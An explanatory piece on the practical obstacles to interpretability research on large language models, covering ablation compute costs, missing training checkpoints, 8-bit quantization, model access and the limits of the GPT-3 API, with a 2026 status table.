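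But compute limits are a poor explanation for why the team ran no ablations on the six larger models. Ablating the 200-million-parameter model would have taken about as much compute as ablating the small six-layer model, which the team did. The team could also have used fewer snapshots or texts. Ablating only the last snapshot of the 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples would have taken about 59 GPU-hours. With so few examples, the estimate for each head would have been noisier and the effects of weaker heads hard to tell from chance, but ablating the heads with the highest induction scores might still have been informative. The team ran its ablations as many small single-GPU jobs, often in spare capacity on Anthropic's cluster. A 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB in 16-bit precision, so it could also have run on one large GPU.

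On the same texts, the gradient scores that Bansal and colleagues used would rank all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B in about 6 GPU-hours, compared with 8,700 for ablation. However, a gradient describes the effect of a small change, not one as large as an ablation.

### Snapshots that nobody saved

The small number of training snapshots also weakened Anthropic's evidence, and more computing power for ablations would not have fixed that. Storage wasn't the obstacle, since two hundred 16-bit copies of the 13-billion-parameter model would take up 5.2 terabytes, less than a quarter of the size of Stanford's Mistral checkpoints.

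Once training is over, the only way to get the missing snapshots is to train again, but the relevant period is short. Repeating the first 5 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1,100 GPU-hours on the same assumption, far less than the full set of ablations. Repeating that period would have given a much better test of whether induction heads and in-context learning appear together in a large model. It would have required the original training setup, so outsiders couldn't have done it for Anthropic's models, however much compute they had.

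### Loading a model in 8 bits

In the summer of 2022, *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) showed how to roughly halve the memory needed to run large models by storing most weights as 8-bit integers, without a measurable loss of performance. The simplest way to convert a set of numbers to 8-bit integers is to multiply each by 127 divided by the largest absolute value in the set, then round. Dividing by the same factor approximately recovers the originals.

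Suppose the numbers are 0.2, −1 and 0.5. The factor is 127, and they become 25, −127 and 64, which convert back to 0.197, −1 and 0.504. If the set also contains 60, the factor drops to about 2.1. The same three numbers then become 0, −2 and 1, which convert back to 0, −0.94 and 0.47, so 0.2 is lost and the other two are less accurate.

Large transformers produce unusually large values in a few outlier dimensions of the hidden state. Dettmers and colleagues therefore split each matrix multiplication in two. Dimensions containing a value with a magnitude of at least 6 stay in 16 bits, along with the matching weights. The rest are multiplied in 8 bits, with a separate scaling factor for each row of the hidden states and each column of the weights. In models up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven dimensions needed 16 bits, so over 99.9% of the values were still in 8 bits. On a 13-billion-parameter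 model, simple 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while the split method left it at 12.45.

Their estimates of the largest model that would run on common hardware show what this meant for researchers.

| Hardware | Total GPU memory | Largest model in 16 bits | Largest model in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Colab (Google's cloud notebooks) | 12 GB | GPT-2 | T5, 11B |
| Colab Pro | 15 GB | GPT-J | OPT-13B |
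| Desktop with four RTX 3090s | 96 GB | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Server with eight RTX 3090s | 192 GB | OPT-66B | OPT-175B or BLOOM |
| Server with eight 40 GB A100s | 320 GB | OPT-66B | OPT-175B or BLOOM |

The method suits experiments that read or replace activations, because each split multiplication gives a 16-bit result and a hook still receives ordinary hidden states. But the largest model that runs on a server leaves little memory for an experiment. The method reduces BLOOM-176B's memory by a factor of 1.96, to about 180 GB, which leaves a total of around 12 GB across the eight cards of the cheaper server.

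Editing is a worse fit for 8-bit weights, since rounding could erase a small change to a weight matrix. A researcher could keep just the edited matrix in 16 bits, which would take 1.2 GB for OPT-175B. ROME also needs gradients, and Dettmers and colleagues focused on running models and did only initial work on 8-bit training. They judged the method by perplexity and task accuracy, which might not reveal changes in the small effects of individual heads or neurons. Anyone comparing an 8-bit BLOOM with a 16-bit GPT-J would first want to repeat the experiment on GPT-J in both formats.

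Loading a model in 8 bits doesn't reduce the number of operations in an ablation study. It can roughly double the speed of very large matrix multiplications, but it may slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. A full set of ablations on OPT-175B would still take tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

### Who could look inside which models

| Researchers | Models they could open | How far they took their experiments |
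|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own private models | Induction-head scores up to 13B, single-head ablations only on small models, readable neurons up to about 50B |
| Meng's group, at three universities | Public models | Tracing up to 20B, ROME up to 6B, MEMIT up to 20B |
| Tom Lieberum, a master's student using EleutherAI's computers | Public models | Induction-head behaviour up to 2.7B |
| Bansal and colleagues | Public OPT models | Gradient ranking and removal of heads at 66B |
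| Users of the GPT-3 API | None | Prompts and outputs only |

When Olsson and colleagues published their results in March 2022, no outsider could rerun any of the analysis on their 13-billion-parameter model. Lieberum's check was useful because it used different models, but that also meant it couldn't detect a mistake in Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, could train unusual small models to answer a single question, such as the ones with smeared keys, and then look for the same pattern in existing large models.

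OPT was meant to reduce this imbalance. Zhang and colleagues complained that only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to large models, which limited research into how and why the models work. But Meta gave out OPT-175B only on request, to academics, people at government and civil-society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Independent volunteers did not clearly qualify. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, describes OPT's licence as limited and non-commercial, which hinders building a product more than studying attention heads.

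The restriction on OPT-175B mattered less after July 2022, when BigScience released BLOOM for anyone to download. From August, 8-bit loading allowed a server with eight consumer graphics cards to run either model. By the end of that summer, slow running times and a shortage of suitable software were still good reasons to avoid models of GPT-3's size altogether, but access and memory no longer were.

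### What the GPT-3 API allowed

OpenAI's API returned text and some token probabilities. Methods for studying a model's internals read or change its activations or weights, so none of them can work with these outputs alone.

A user could still run the parts of these experiments that need only inputs and outputs. For example, replacing the subject of "The Space Needle is in downtown" with another building and comparing the probability of "Seattle" before and after gives the total effect of the subject on the answer, but not the indirect effect of any hidden state. Even the total effect may be unavailable if the service lists only the most likely tokens, since "Seattle" could drop off the list after the change.

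A user with GPT-3's probability for every token of a long text could calculate how much its loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens. But Anthropic found a drop of about 0.4 in models with two to 40 layers, so finding the same drop in GPT-3 would reveal almost nothing about the mechanism behind it. A user could also check whether GPT-3 continues a repeated random sequence. It presumably does, but the standard induction mechanism, pointer arithmetic or something else could produce that result.

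### The main obstacle in each case

If a gap remains when the model is small and public, neither compute nor access can be the main problem. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they couldn't reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, and this was just as true of their two-layer models, which cost almost nothing to run. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the MLPs in GPT-2 small. The obstacle there was a lack of theory. Labour is harder to separate from cost, because a team may not have time even for inexpensive experiments. Meng and colleagues asked 15 unpaid volunteers to spend less than half an hour each judging text from GPT-2 XL. Repeating this for GPT-J would have taken a few minutes of editing and another few hours of people's time.

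| What researchers had not done by the end of 2022 | Main obstacle | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated every head of Anthropic's 13B model throughout training | Compute | Still expensive for models of this size |
| Ablated the likeliest induction heads in its finished version | Probably labour and priorities | Researchers have done this on other models up to 20B |
| Observed induction heads forming in a 13B model at close intervals | Too few snapshots | Pythia helps up to 12B, but OLMo's first checkpoint after the start comes too late |
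| Applied ROME to GPT-NeoX-20B | Probably labour, with limited memory | Solved in 2023 |
| Examined GPT-3's hidden states from outside OpenAI | Access | Unchanged for closed models |
| Explained what MLPs contribute to a circuit | Missing theory | Partly solved |

Of the obstacles, access has changed least. The National Deep Inference Fabric has made large open models easier to study, but not closed ones. Anthropic's 2026 study of the Jacobian lens used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. Outsiders can run the published code on an open model, but if the result differs, they can't tell whether the method is flawed or the two models work differently.

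Some problems that were held back by missing theory now require compute instead. Attribution graphs can follow a computation through a model's MLPs, but only after someone trains transcoders for that model. More GPUs help with that training, but not with the graphs' failure to explain where attention heads attend, which is also a problem in GPT-2 small.
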